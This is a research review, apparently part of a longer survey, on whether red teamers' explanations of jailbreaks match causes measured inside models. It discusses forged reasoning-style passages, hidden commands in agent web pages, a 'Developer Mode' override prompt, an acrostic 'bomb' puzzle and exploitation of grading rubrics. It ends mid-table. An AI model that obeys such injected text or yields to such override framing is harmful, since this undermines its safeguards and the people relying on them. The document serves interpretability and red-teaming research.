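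The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the researchers substituted absurd reasons, such as the color of the user's shirt, and 63% of the time with plausible ones. When they had a language model rewrite the passages to keep the argument but lose the style of the target model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. This is close to a matched replacement, and it shows that the style helped cause the attack's success and that the quality of the argument hardly mattered, though an attacker who had written a clever justification would naturally credit the justification.

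Ye and colleagues trained probes to recognize the source of a text so they could measure how style affects models internally. Source and style go together in ordinary conversations, so the team put the same passages of web text inside each kind of tag, which meant that a probe could learn only the tag's effect. On a conversation about gardening, the probes assigned the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's text.

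In the jailbreaks, the forged passages averaged 79% on the same measure, compared with 68% for the models' genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions. The lowest-scoring attempts succeeded 9% of the time, and the highest-scoring 90%.

That last comparison is not fully independent because it pools the original passages with the rewritten ones, so anything else the rewriting changed could have lowered both the score and the success rate. In a second, more convincing experiment, the team hid one fixed command in web pages that an AI agent had to summarize, and varied only the text around it across 212 templates. The more the command registered as coming from the user, the more often the agent obeyed, from 2% of the time in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for which source the template claimed.

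Ye and colleagues changed the prompt but did not edit the model's activations. Both the probe's reading and the answer changed, which would happen if role confusion caused the compliance, but also if the style affected each of them separately. Lowering the "reasoning" signal directly, without changing the prompt, would test whether role confusion was the cause, much as Chowdhury and colleagues tested role-play by restoring a harmfulness signal.

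The probes covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, unusually large for this research. Most of the other studies relied mainly on models with about 1 to 14 billion, although Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion and Chua and colleagues repeated part of their work on models with 70 to 72 billion. None of these studies could examine the internals of the leading commercial models, where the same attack might work differently.

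If role confusion is the right account, it applies to both users who jailbreak chatbots and web pages that hijack agents, which security researchers generally treat as separate problems. A red teamer might describe the first as persuasion and the second as a hidden command. In these experiments, both attacks succeeded more often when the model's activations represented the attacker's text as coming from a more trusted role. Ye and colleagues leave open whether other families of attack work this way too.

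## Tracing one successful jailbreak inside a model

Red teamers usually explain one attack at a time, whereas most studies of model internals average over many. A few researchers have instead traced a single jailbreak, which makes it easier to compare their findings with how the attacker might explain it. They mostly use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into parts that people can try to name, and activation patching, which involves copying activations from one prompt into another to see how the output changes.

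### Splitting activations into features

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that tries to untangle them. From an activation x it computes a much longer list of feature strengths z₁, z₂, … zₘ, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction d for each active feature:

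x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The standard training method minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalizes the network for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used this method to split the 4,096 numbers at one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into 131,072 features.

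Training produces directions without names. People or another language model label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and describing what those passages have in common, so the label is a guess based on examples.

### Copying activations between prompts

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two landmarks. You run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrite some of its activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, the part you overwrote carries information about the landmark. The two prompts have the same grammar and ask for the same kind of fact, so overwriting parts of the model that handle only those features doesn't change the answer.

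Copying activations from a run that shows some behavior into one that doesn't can show what is enough to restore the behavior, while copying in the other direction can show what the behavior depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. If a model refuses only when two signals are both present, removing either one ends the refusal, but restoring just one after both are lost doesn't bring it back. If either signal is enough on its own, restoring one brings the refusal back, but removing only one doesn't end it.

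### How LOCA builds an explanation

Kumar and Ahuja combined these tools in a method called LOCA, which they present in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. LOCA takes a plain request that a model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. It then looks for a small set of feature changes that make the model refuse the jailbreak too, working on one layer at a time:

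1. It matches the tokens of the two prompts. The jailbreak is usually much longer, so LOCA repeats the plain request's activations until the lengths agree. The formatting tokens at the end are the same in both prompts and match one to one.
2. It estimates how much each possible change would help. A change takes the jailbreak's activation at one token and moves it along one feature's direction until it is level with the matching token of the plain request.
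3. It makes the best change and runs the rest of the model.
4. It recalculates the estimates, because one change can alter the effect of another, and repeats the process until refusal returns or it has made 20 changes.

LOCA judges progress by the probabilities that the model gives to the first token of its reply. If pₒ stands for these probabilities after the original request and pⱼ for those after the jailbreak, the gap between them is

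KL(pₒ ‖ pⱼ) = Σ pₒ(w) log [pₒ(w) / pⱼ(w)],

summed over every possible token w. The gap is zero when both prompts give the same probabilities.

Testing every change directly would take far too long. One prompt that Kumar and Ahuja examined has about 670 tokens, and the autoencoder has more than 125,000 features, so there are some 80 million possible changes at a single layer. LOCA instead uses a first-order estimate, which assumes that the gap changes at a constant rate:

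estimated change in the gap = (rate at which the gap changes along the feature's direction) × (distance the patch would move the activation).

In symbols, for token i and feature direction v,

d(i, v) = [∇KL(pₒ ‖ pⱼ)ᵀv] × [(hₒ − hⱼ)ᵀv],

where hⱼ is the jailbreak's activation at token i, hₒ is the plain request's activation at the matching token, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to hⱼ. If the gap grows by 0.5 for each unit along v, and the patch would move the activation back by 2 units, the estimate is 0.5 × (−2) = −1. LOCA picks the change with the most negative estimate. Across 28,000 changes in a Llama model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the real effects, although they were less accurate in the earliest layer tested.

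Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and two Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. They took jailbreaks from the dataset that Kirch and colleagues built, keeping those where the model had refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. This left 225 for Llama, 222 for Qwen, 334 for the small Gemma and 438 for the large one, of which they ran 140. (A caption gives 50 for the main comparison.)

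On Llama, LOCA restored refusal after about six changes on average. On the other models, it took roughly 9 to 12 changes in the layers where LOCA worked well. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to this task, often failed even after 20 changes. Those methods averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose all their changes at once. LOCA also did worse when the researchers made it do the same, so its advantage probably comes from treating tokens separately and recalculating after each change.

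These results define "refusal" narrowly, though. LOCA counts a reply as a refusal if its most likely first token matches that of the original refusal. For 10% of the eligible Llama jailbreaks in the wider dataset, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word. In one case, the model began its reply to the jailbreak with a refusal and then gave an unrestricted answer. Another jailbreak asked for a list numbered in Roman numerals, so the reply opened with "I", as the model's refusals often do. LOCA has almost nothing to correct in such cases, even though the model goes on to comply.

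To check beyond the first token, Kumar and Ahuja had an automated judge grade complete replies to 50 Llama jailbreaks. LOCA still did better than the earlier methods, but these replies were produced after all 20 changes. The figure of six changes therefore applies only to making a reply begin like a refusal, and a complete refusal may take more.

### A "Developer Mode" prompt

Kumar and Ahuja examined one attack on Llama in detail. In the prompt, the attacker tells the model that it is running in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asks how to get firearms illegally. The attacker would probably say that the mode made the model think its usual rules no longer applied.

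LOCA restored refusal with two changes in layer 11, or with five in layer 3:

| Layer | Token changed | What the feature usually responds to | Change | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant", in the formatting before the reply | Harmful requests | Strengthened | 0.77 |
| 11 | Punctuation in the prompt | Requests for computer code | Weakened | 0.04 |
| 3 | Part of the word "fabricating" | Generic text, with no clear pattern | Weakened | 4.03 |
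| 3 | "assistant", in the formatting before the reply | Newsletters, cookies and logins | Weakened | 2.71 |
| 3 | Punctuation in the prompt | Periods in text about chemical companies | Weakened | 0.99 |
| 3 | A period elsewhere in the prompt | Periods in text about chemical companies | Weakened | 0.77 |
| 3 | Marker that ends the user's turn | Harmless questions | Strengthened | 0.40 |

The gaps are easier to read as probabilities. If the model almost always starts its reply to the plain request with the same token, a gap of 4.03 means that it starts its reply to the jailbreak with that token about 2% of the time. A gap of 0.77 corresponds to about 46%, 0.40 to 67% and 0.04 to 96%. So the layer 11 changes almost completely restored the start of a refusal, while the layer 3 changes only made it the most likely start.

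Kumar and Ahuja conclude from layer 11 that the jailbreak suppressed a refusal concept linked to harmful prompts and led the model to treat operating in Developer Mode like answering harmless coding questions. The attacker would probably have said instead that the mode gave the model permission to ignore its rules.

The conclusion about the harmful-request feature has better support, since strengthening that feature took the model most of the way back to refusing. But the feature may not represent harm. After harmful requests, it is active in the formatting before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations depend mostly on whether the model is about to refuse. It could equally signal a coming refusal. The result would then show only that the jailbreak worked by making the model less inclined to refuse, which is true of almost any jailbreak.

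The coding explanation is more speculative. The word "Developer" could easily activate a coding feature without the model treating the request as a coding question. Features with coding labels also appear when the prompt doesn't mention developers. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for features that help cause the same Llama model and a small Gemma to refuse plain harmful requests. Most of the features they found had labels about programming or punctuation. They suspect that these features represent general grammatical structure, or that the texts used to label them were unrepresentative. The cases differ because their features supported refusal, while the one in the Developer Mode prompt worked against it. Still, a coding label is weak evidence that the jailbreak worked because of coding.

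A tester could test the attacker's explanation against the researchers' by replacing "Developer Mode" with an equally privileged mode that has nothing to do with software. The attack should work about as well if permission matters, but get weaker if the link with coding matters.

Layer 3 is even harder to interpret. Kumar and Ahuja say the first feature has no clear pattern, yet they take the change to it as evidence that the model believed it was harmless to fabricate information. That interpretation seems to come from the word "fabricating" in the prompt, since the feature's label doesn't support it. They read most of the later changes as weakening harmless concepts, which fits their view that the jailbreak made the request seem innocent. The last change instead strengthens a feature for harmless questions, and the model then refuses. They say they have probably misinterpreted this feature.

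They may have misinterpreted the others too. It would be odd to doubt only the label that contradicts the story. This resembles the mistake in the confabulation experiments, where people picked a plausible cause and overlooked one that seemed irrelevant. The measurements do show that the five changes together restored the start of a refusal, but the interpretation of those changes could be wrong.

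### Restoring refusal without finding what removed it

Even a correct label would leave a gap in the explanation. Strengthening a harmful-request feature might overcome whatever the jailbreak did without reversing it, just as a louder alarm can wake someone whom a sleeping pill has kept asleep.

This problem gets worse in later layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying the entire activation just before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. Copying that activation from a refused request into a jailbreak would therefore make the model refuse, no matter how the jailbreak worked. LOCA leaves out the last layer and copies only individual features, but it also needs fewer changes in later layers. A short explanation in a late layer may only show that the decision is easy to overwrite there.

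LOCA also isn't guaranteed to find the shortest explanation, because it picks the best change at each step without looking ahead. It might choose six changes when two that looked less promising on their own would also restore refusal. Kumar and Ahuja found, to their surprise, that LOCA worked about as well when it matched the prompts' tokens at random. They suggest that most tokens in a refused request carry similar information about safety. If so, many sets of changes could restore refusal, and the set LOCA finds is only one possible explanation.

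Patching in the opposite direction would test whether the two layer 11 features help explain the original success. A researcher would run the refused request with those features set to the values they had in the jailbreak, changing nothing else. If the model complied, this would be good evidence that changing those features is enough to remove refusal. If it still refused, the result would be harder to interpret, because other parts of the model might be compensating. Prakash and colleagues found features that were inactive on a harmful request but became active when the researchers suppressed others, and then helped maintain the refusal.

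### A hidden word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a jailbreak in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which show which features influenced one another and the next token. The features come from a "replacement model", which swaps some of the original's parts for 30 million more interpretable ones. Because the replacement only approximates the original, the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

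The attack was a word puzzle. The model had to combine the first letters of the words in a nonsense phrase, which spelled "bomb", and immediately explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, gave a sentence of basic information and then declined to go into detail, so the jailbreak only partly succeeded. When the team asked plainly how to make a bomb, the model refused from the start.

The attacker might say that the puzzle hid the dangerous word, and the graph supports this explanation. The model could spell out the word without first understanding it because different features promoted different letters. It did not combine them into the concept of a bomb before it had written the word, so it could not have used that concept to recognize the danger earlier.

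But the explanation doesn't cover why the model kept going once the word had appeared. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't find the reason from the graph, because it traces the influence of active features and the features for refusal were mostly inactive. They guessed that the model had recognized the reference to a bomb but had not connected it with the request to make something.

They tested this guess by activating a feature for making a bomb just after the model wrote the word. This could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general, at a range of strengths, raised the chance of refusal from almost nothing to only 6%, so the effect did not come from just any reminder of bombs. However, the team set the successful feature to ten times the strength it reached naturally a few words later. The result therefore shows that making this connection can trigger refusal,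 but is weaker evidence that its absence caused the delay.

The graph also suggested that the model stopped complying after one sentence because the start of a new sentence gave it an opportunity to refuse. When the team switched off features for new sentences, the model mostly refused even more directly if its attention patterns were frozen, but carried on complying if they were free to change. The second result supports the idea that sentence breaks matter, but it also means that the main mechanism ran through attention, which the graph did not explain. The jailbreak also became somewhat more effective when the prompt required the model to write without punctuation, which gives the idea some further support.

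Another prompt change suggests that the puzzle alone does not explain the jailbreak. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced a word in the phrase with another that had the same first letter, the model became very likely to refuse a few words into its answer. The puzzle and its solution were the same, so the exact wording also mattered, for a reason they do not identify. An attacker who happened to choose the more effective word would probably not think to mention it when explaining why the jailbreak worked.

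The team presents the case as a partial account, and Prakash and colleagues say it did not reach a definitive explanation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and this case was one of those successes, so the published cases may make jailbreaks look easier to explain than they are.

### How researchers can mislead themselves

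A researcher looking at a list of labeled features, like a red teamer looking at a finished prompt, can usually find a sensible explanation. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much evidence a readable label provides by training autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard test of how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did as well at editing specific facts in the model (0.73 versus 0.72). Their other parts still learned from the data, so their features weren't meaningless. But a clear label and a successful edit are evidently not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

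Labels can also be poor guides to when a feature is active. Prakash and colleagues showed three people each feature's description and the texts that activated it most, and asked which kinds of harm it covered. The majority answer matched the feature's real activity on harmful requests only 13.42% of the time. The task was difficult because people could choose any combination of five categories or none, but the result is still a reason to check when a feature is active on the prompts being studied before relying on its label. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, so a second autoencoder might give a different explanation of the same jailbreak.

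Patching can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that changing an activation along one direction can produce the expected output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and is (4, 0) for one prompt and (0, 0) for another. Nothing later in the model uses the first number. The second could change the answer, but it is zero for both prompts. If you patch from the first prompt into the second along the diagonal between the two axes, you get (2, 2). The second number is now 2, so the answer may change. The model doesn't use the diagonal direction to tell the prompts apart, but the patch can make it look as if it does.

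Makelov and colleagues argue that this is less likely in the main stream of activations that passes between layers, which is where LOCA makes its changes. Choosing directions by their effect can still exaggerate their importance. In one example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, a direction trained to change a small Qwen model's answer moved the output three times as far as copying the whole activation did, because the rest of the activation pushed the output the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of to maximize the effect. LOCA is designed to match the refused request's output, which should limit the problem, but it still searches millions of changes for the ones with the largest estimated benefit.

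Interventions are useful partly because they can cast doubt on a plausible explanation. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared graphs for 30 attack prompts on Llama 2 7B with graphs for harmless prompts. Four attacks succeeded. One measure of how much the paths through the graph changed had a correlation of 0.46 with success, but removing the top three features stopped none of the four attacks. The team infers that the weakness is spread over many pathways. That may be right, but removal would also have failed if the graphs had identified the wrong features. Some of the harmless prompts were about unrelated topics such as photosynthesis, so part of the difference between the graphs may have had nothing to do with the attack.

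Anthropic's researchers also had to give up a natural guess about how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention and found no clear evidence that the model first works out the color and then compares it with the one in the question. Instead, some attention heads respond when the banana and the color fit together, and others respond when they clash. Changing the color features that these heads read was enough to turn the answer from yes to no. The new method did support some earlier hypotheses, such as one about how the model finds the opposite of a word.

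The best protection is to commit to an interpretation before seeing the result, as Lindsey and colleagues did by labeling and grouping their features before measuring the effects of changing them. Controls also help. Prakash and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen active features and found almost no effect on refusal, which is good evidence that the effect was specific to the features they had picked. A similar control would be useful for the Developer Mode prompt. The coding explanation would be more plausible if weakening other coding features also restored refusal, but the label would explain very little if weakening unrelated features by a similar amount worked just as well.

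A researcher could also test whether the feature explains the effect of the attacker's words by removing the mention of Developer Mode from the prompt and measuring both the feature and the reply. If the model started refusing but the coding feature barely changed, the attacker would have been right that the mode mattered, but the researchers would have been wrong about why. If both changed, the researcher could restore the feature to its original strength. If the model then complied again, that would show that the phrase worked at least partly through that feature, even if "coding" is the wrong label for it.

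## Scoring attackers' explanations against measured causes

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of red teamers' explanations. Such a test would take attacks that people had explained, remove or replace the parts they credited, and count how often those parts mattered. Li and colleagues published hundreds of annotated attacks but ran no ablations on them. Researchers who ran ablations mostly wrote their own prompts or took them from the internet, so they had no attacker's explanation to check. The "Developer Mode" prompt in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* came from a dataset of ready-made attack methods and also had no attacker's explanation to check.

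The nearest precedents come from work on text classifiers, where researchers have long asked whether an explanation describes what a model did or only sounds right.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. In their example, a judge sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, because the judge will believe the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

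The classifier research asks only whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and not whether red teamers describe their own thinking accurately.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do this wouldn't need an explanation. Senior red teamers who approve the annotations that seem sensible are measuring plausibility. Usefulness doesn't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because they would trust the answers with nicer-looking explanations, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Similarly, if careful red teamers write clearer notes and also find more reliable attacks,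 a developer would do well to fix the clearly explained attacks first, even if every explanation was wrong.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two simple measures of faithfulness. Suppose someone claims that a classifier relied on certain words r in a text x. Let m be the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

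sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

If the classifier relied on those words, removing them should make it much less confident, so comprehensiveness should be high. If the words are enough on their own, the classifier should stay about as confident when it sees nothing else, so sufficiency should be close to zero. (The name is confusing, because a lower score means that the words are more sufficient.)

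Both measures work for jailbreaks if you replace the classifier's confidence with the compliance rate and always keep the harmful request in the prompt. In the invented example from the discussion of factorial designs, the model complied with 2% of plain requests, 6% with a persona, 40% with a format demand and 70% with both. The scores, in percentage points, are:

| Part the attacker credits | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
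|---|---|---|
| Persona | 70 − 40 = 30 | 70 − 6 = 64 |
| Format demand | 70 − 6 = 64 | 70 − 40 = 30 |

The persona's high sufficiency score means that the persona alone explains little of the attack's success. Some mistakes can be seen only by using both scores. If either part alone had raised compliance to 70%, each would score zero on both measures, because each would be enough to make the attack work and neither would be necessary.

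DeYoung and colleagues used seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for the right answer, such as the phrases that make a movie review positive. They then compared several ways of ranking words by their importance to a classifier. One used attention, the weights that the classifier itself assigns to words. Another, called LIME, repeatedly alters the text and fits a simple model to the results. These are the scores for movie reviews:

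| Ranking method | Agreement with human markings (1 is perfect) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

LIME's choices resembled the human ones only slightly more than random choices did, but removing them lowered the classifier's confidence about three times as much. Someone choosing between LIME and attention by how human their reasons looked would have picked attention, the less faithful method. On a dataset of sentence pairs, however, LIME did better than attention on both measures.

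Those classifiers were small and are now old, but newer models' explanations can also be more plausible without being more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models explain their decisions by editing a text until the decision should change. One prompting method tended to produce more human-like edits, but these were not always the most faithful.

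The people who marked evidence for ERASER's datasets were explaining the right answer, not what a model had done, so their markings are only a rough stand-in for a red teamer's explanation.

### Writers who said why they had fooled a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) came closer in *Adversarial NLI*. They paid crowdworkers to fool a model that judged whether a statement followed from a short passage. The worker wrote a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, as instructed, and saw the probability the model gave each option. If the model chose the right option, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. If it chose a wrong one, the worker explained why they thought it had failed.

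Much like red teamers, these workers attacked a model by trial and error and then explained each success. In one example, the passage reported a journalist's assassination, and the worker wrote that another individual "laid waste to" him. The model failed to classify this statement as following from the passage. The worker guessed that it hadn't recognized the phrase, which would be easy to test by changing the phrase to "killed" and running the model again. Nie and colleagues had other people check the workers' labels but not their reasons, though they released the reasons for others to study.

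Some workers didn't explain the model's mistake. When the model accepted a statement that melee weapons are good for ranged combat, the worker wrote only that they are not, which explains why the statement is false but not why the model accepted it. Of the six examples printed in this paper and in a follow-up analysis, only two suggest what made the statement difficult for the model. Six hand-picked examples aren't enough to tell how common this problem is, but red teamers' notes could easily have the same problem if they describe what a prompt does instead of why it worked.

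The workers were also unlikely to learn why their statements succeeded. In the second and third rounds, the system chose one of several models at random for each attempt. A worker whose fourth statement succeeded might credit its wording, even if the third would have fooled the same model.

The follow-up, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), shows how easily labels can be mistaken for causes. An expert spent several hundred hours tagging 3,200 pairs of passages and statements with the kinds of reasoning they involved, such as working out someone's age from a date, adding a tag only when that reasoning helped to determine the correct answer. The tags therefore describe what a person has to work out. A pair tagged as numerical may have fooled the model with an unusual word rather than its numbers.

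Some jailbreak taxonomies include an explanation in the definition of a category. Pan and colleagues define one of their three families of attack as assigning identities or principles, "thereby overriding the model's ethical guidelines". Anyone who puts an attack in that family is also making a claim about what happens inside the model, even if they don't mean to.

### Comparing usual explanations with measurements

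Without a direct test, the best available check is to compare the usual explanations for each family of attack with experiments on similar attacks. Because the explanations and experiments concern different prompts, the last column below shows whether the usual explanation fits the evidence, not whether any particular attacker was right. Cells are empty where there are no good measurements.

| Attack family | Usual explanation | Changes to the prompt | Measurements inside models | Agreement |
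|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | The model got into character and lost sight of the harm | Personas helped, but other parts could matter more | Harm still registered, but had less influence on the reply | Right about the prompt, wrong about the harm |
| Persuasion | The argument made the request seem innocent | Persuasion raised compliance with borderline requests | The harmfulness signal usually stayed high | Right about the prompt, mostly wrong about the model |
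| Obfuscation | The model didn't notice the dangerous words | Replacing trigger words got past one defense | A code disguise lowered the harmfulness signal | Mostly |
| Change of genre | The model treated the request as literature | Poems raised compliance, but perhaps not because of the verse | | Unclear |
| Gradual escalation | Earlier turns built up trust or context | Extra tries explained some attacks but not others | | Depends on the attack |
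| False authority | The model deferred to an expert | A famous expert worked better than a stranger, but perhaps worse than no one | Strengthening a harmful-request feature helped restore refusal in one "Developer Mode" prompt | Partly right about the prompt |

The persona findings come from Chowdhury and colleagues and from an ablation by Yu and colleagues. Meincke and colleagues supplied the prompt findings on persuasion and authority, and Zhao and colleagues supplied the internal finding on persuasion. For obfuscation, Li's red teamers provided the evidence about trigger words, and Chua and colleagues made the internal measurement. Bisconti, Sorokoletova and their colleagues studied poems, and Zhang and colleagues studied conversations.

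Attackers' explanations seem most accurate for obfuscation, but only when they make the general claim that hiding dangerous words helps. Hughes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the random text changes that succeeded and the content of the request. Models given lists of successful and failed prompts also did not identify any difference between them. An attacker who explained why one particular scrambling of letters had worked would probably be inventing a reason.

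Full transcripts can be misleading about whether an attack needed gradual escalation. Li and colleagues report that 91.62% of their red teamers' successful attacks on one benchmark took more than one turn, and they describe these attacks as requiring the extra turns, but nobody tested shorter versions. In *PsychJail* (2026), a trained attacking model held persuasive conversations with four small open models. It succeeded on the first turn for 63 to 71% of requests, and its successful attacks took an average of 1.2 to 1.4 turns. The attacker often kept going after it had succeeded, so someone reading the transcripts could easily credit a slow build-up for a success that came before it. Counting tactics across whole conversations would likewise mix the persuasion that worked with whatever came later. The models that Li and colleagues tested had extra defenses, so their red teamers may well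 have needed more turns.

How well authority seems to explain an attack's success depends heavily on which wordings are compared. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) hid commands in material that an AI agent would read, and worded them in four ways. The authoritative wording succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, a merely helpful wording in 11, and the neutral wording in 5. Twenty runs are too few to measure such differences well, and hijacking an agent isn't the same as getting a model to answer a forbidden question. Even so, an attacker who had tried only the authoritative and neutral wordings would have had no reason to suspect that authority wasn't needed.

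### How an explanation can be right about the prompt and silent about the model

A persona can be a real cause of compliance even if it acts through activations that no attacker could name. Similarly, someone can be right that coffee kept them awake without having heard of adenosine, the brain chemical that caffeine blocks. An attacker who credits the persona can be right about what to change in the prompt without knowing which activations changed in the model.

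Attackers are unlikely to guess the internal cause of a jailbreak. When LOCA searched a Llama model for changes that would restore refusal, the changes it chose in early layers fell mostly on the words of the user's prompt. By the middle layers, they fell mostly on punctuation and on the formatting tokens before the reply. An attacker would be unlikely to write in an annotation that a jailbreak worked because of a period. The period itself probably doesn't matter, and the model has more likely stored information about earlier words at that position.

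Researchers can test whether part of a prompt works through particular activations without any help from the attacker. Chowdhury and colleagues did this by taking activations from a role-play prompt with one part removed and patching them into the full prompt.

An attacker's explanation can conflict with findings about the model's internals only when it makes a claim about the model. For example, such findings could refute "The persona stopped it from noticing the harm" but not "The persona made it comply", which only describes the prompt's effect. A fair test would score these claims separately, so that attackers still get credit for a correct claim about the prompt when they add a wrong theory about the model.

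### A study that would settle the question

The best template for such a study is the method in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). It turns each explanation into a prediction about an edited prompt, so researchers don't need to know the true cause of a behavior. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. The explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. If so, renaming them should help. After they were renamed, the error fell from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30.

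Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behavior if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moves the rate by at most 15. They leave out edits in between to allow for chance variation, since each version gets only 30 replies. A study of red teamers would need several additions, because an AI agent proposed the explanations they tested and they studied unexpected behavior in general.

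**Explanations before and after success.** Before each attempt, the red teamer would write down what they were changing and how likely they thought it was to work. After a success, they would explain it, with "I don't know" and "luck" as acceptable answers. The software would save every draft and reply. If the explanation cited a persona that the plan didn't mention, the red teamer might have thought of that reason only in hindsight. A randomly chosen half of the red teamers would skip the first step, since writing a plan could change how people attack.

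The form would also have to let people credit several parts of an attack. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers. Nineteen used ciphers, and some combined several strategies. All 28 were templates that work with any request, so each could be run on many requests to test whether an explanation holds beyond the request that prompted it.

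**Predictions about edited prompts.** Someone else would write altered versions of each successful prompt, and the red teamer would predict how often each would work before anyone ran them. For the invented prompt with the 70% success rate, a red teamer who credits the persona might predict 10% without the persona and 65% without the format demand. The true rates are 40% and 6%, so the predictions are off by 30 and 59 points, or about 45 on average. Someone who had no idea which part mattered and guessed 35% for both would be off by only 17 points on average. The red teamer would therefore score worse than the guesser, despite naming a real cause that would earn some credit on a multiple-choice form.

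The people who divide the prompts into parts and write replacements for the ablation shouldn't see the explanations, or they might divide a prompt in a way that favors one. If a prompt has four parts and each is either kept or replaced, there are 16 combinations. With 50 runs of each, one attack takes 800 runs and 200 attacks take 160,000, all of which a program can do on an open model. Attacks that rarely work again should stay in the study, because they may have worked by luck, and keeping them would show whether red teamers can tell.

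Attackers' scores should come from an independent judge, not from a grader they can learn to exploit. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes some 3,000 hours of red teaming against a set of filters, in which participants mainly exploited the way the rubric graded answers instead of getting around the defenses. A red teamer could then credit a clever disguise for a success that came from satisfying the rubric.

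A judge could distort the results if it made more mistakes on some versions of a prompt than on others. For example, a persona might make answers sound more harmful without making them more useful. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, checked for this by having a person label 250 replies from four experimental conditions. Using the person's labels instead of the judge's didn't reverse any of the main comparisons.

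People who see only the finished prompt should answer the same questions as the red teamers for the same pay, the comparison Nisbett and Wilson proposed. A second group should also see the full log of drafts and replies. If the red teamers did better than the first group but no better than the second, their advantage would come from information that developers could get by saving the logs.

Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that the baseline could be hard to beat. They gave an AI agent a transcript and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the model's behavior. Output from three tools for reading the model's activations influenced the agent's predictions but didn't improve them, because it misled the agent about as often as it helped. Tools that describe activations almost always mentioned both the feature and the behavior, but one of them stated that the feature caused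 the behavior for only 0.6% of the true claims. Red teamers do state causes, which might make their explanations more useful or might only mean that they are wrong with more confidence.

Researchers can test an explanation such as "it didn't notice the harm" by measuring a harmfulness signal inside the model, but many other claims about the model are too vague to test this way. The measurement can also be at fault. Wagle and colleagues suggest that they may have failed to restore refusal because they removed the features that each attack activated most strongly, which need not be the most influential ones. Researchers should use an internal measurement to mark a red teamer wrong only after they have shown that editing the measured signal restores refusal.

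### From agreement to a score

The simplest result would be how often the part that a red teamer credits most is also the part with the largest measured effect. But some matches would occur by chance. Suppose the study covers 200 attacks, each with a persona, a scenario and answer rules:

| Part | Red teamers credit it most | Ablation finds the largest effect | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
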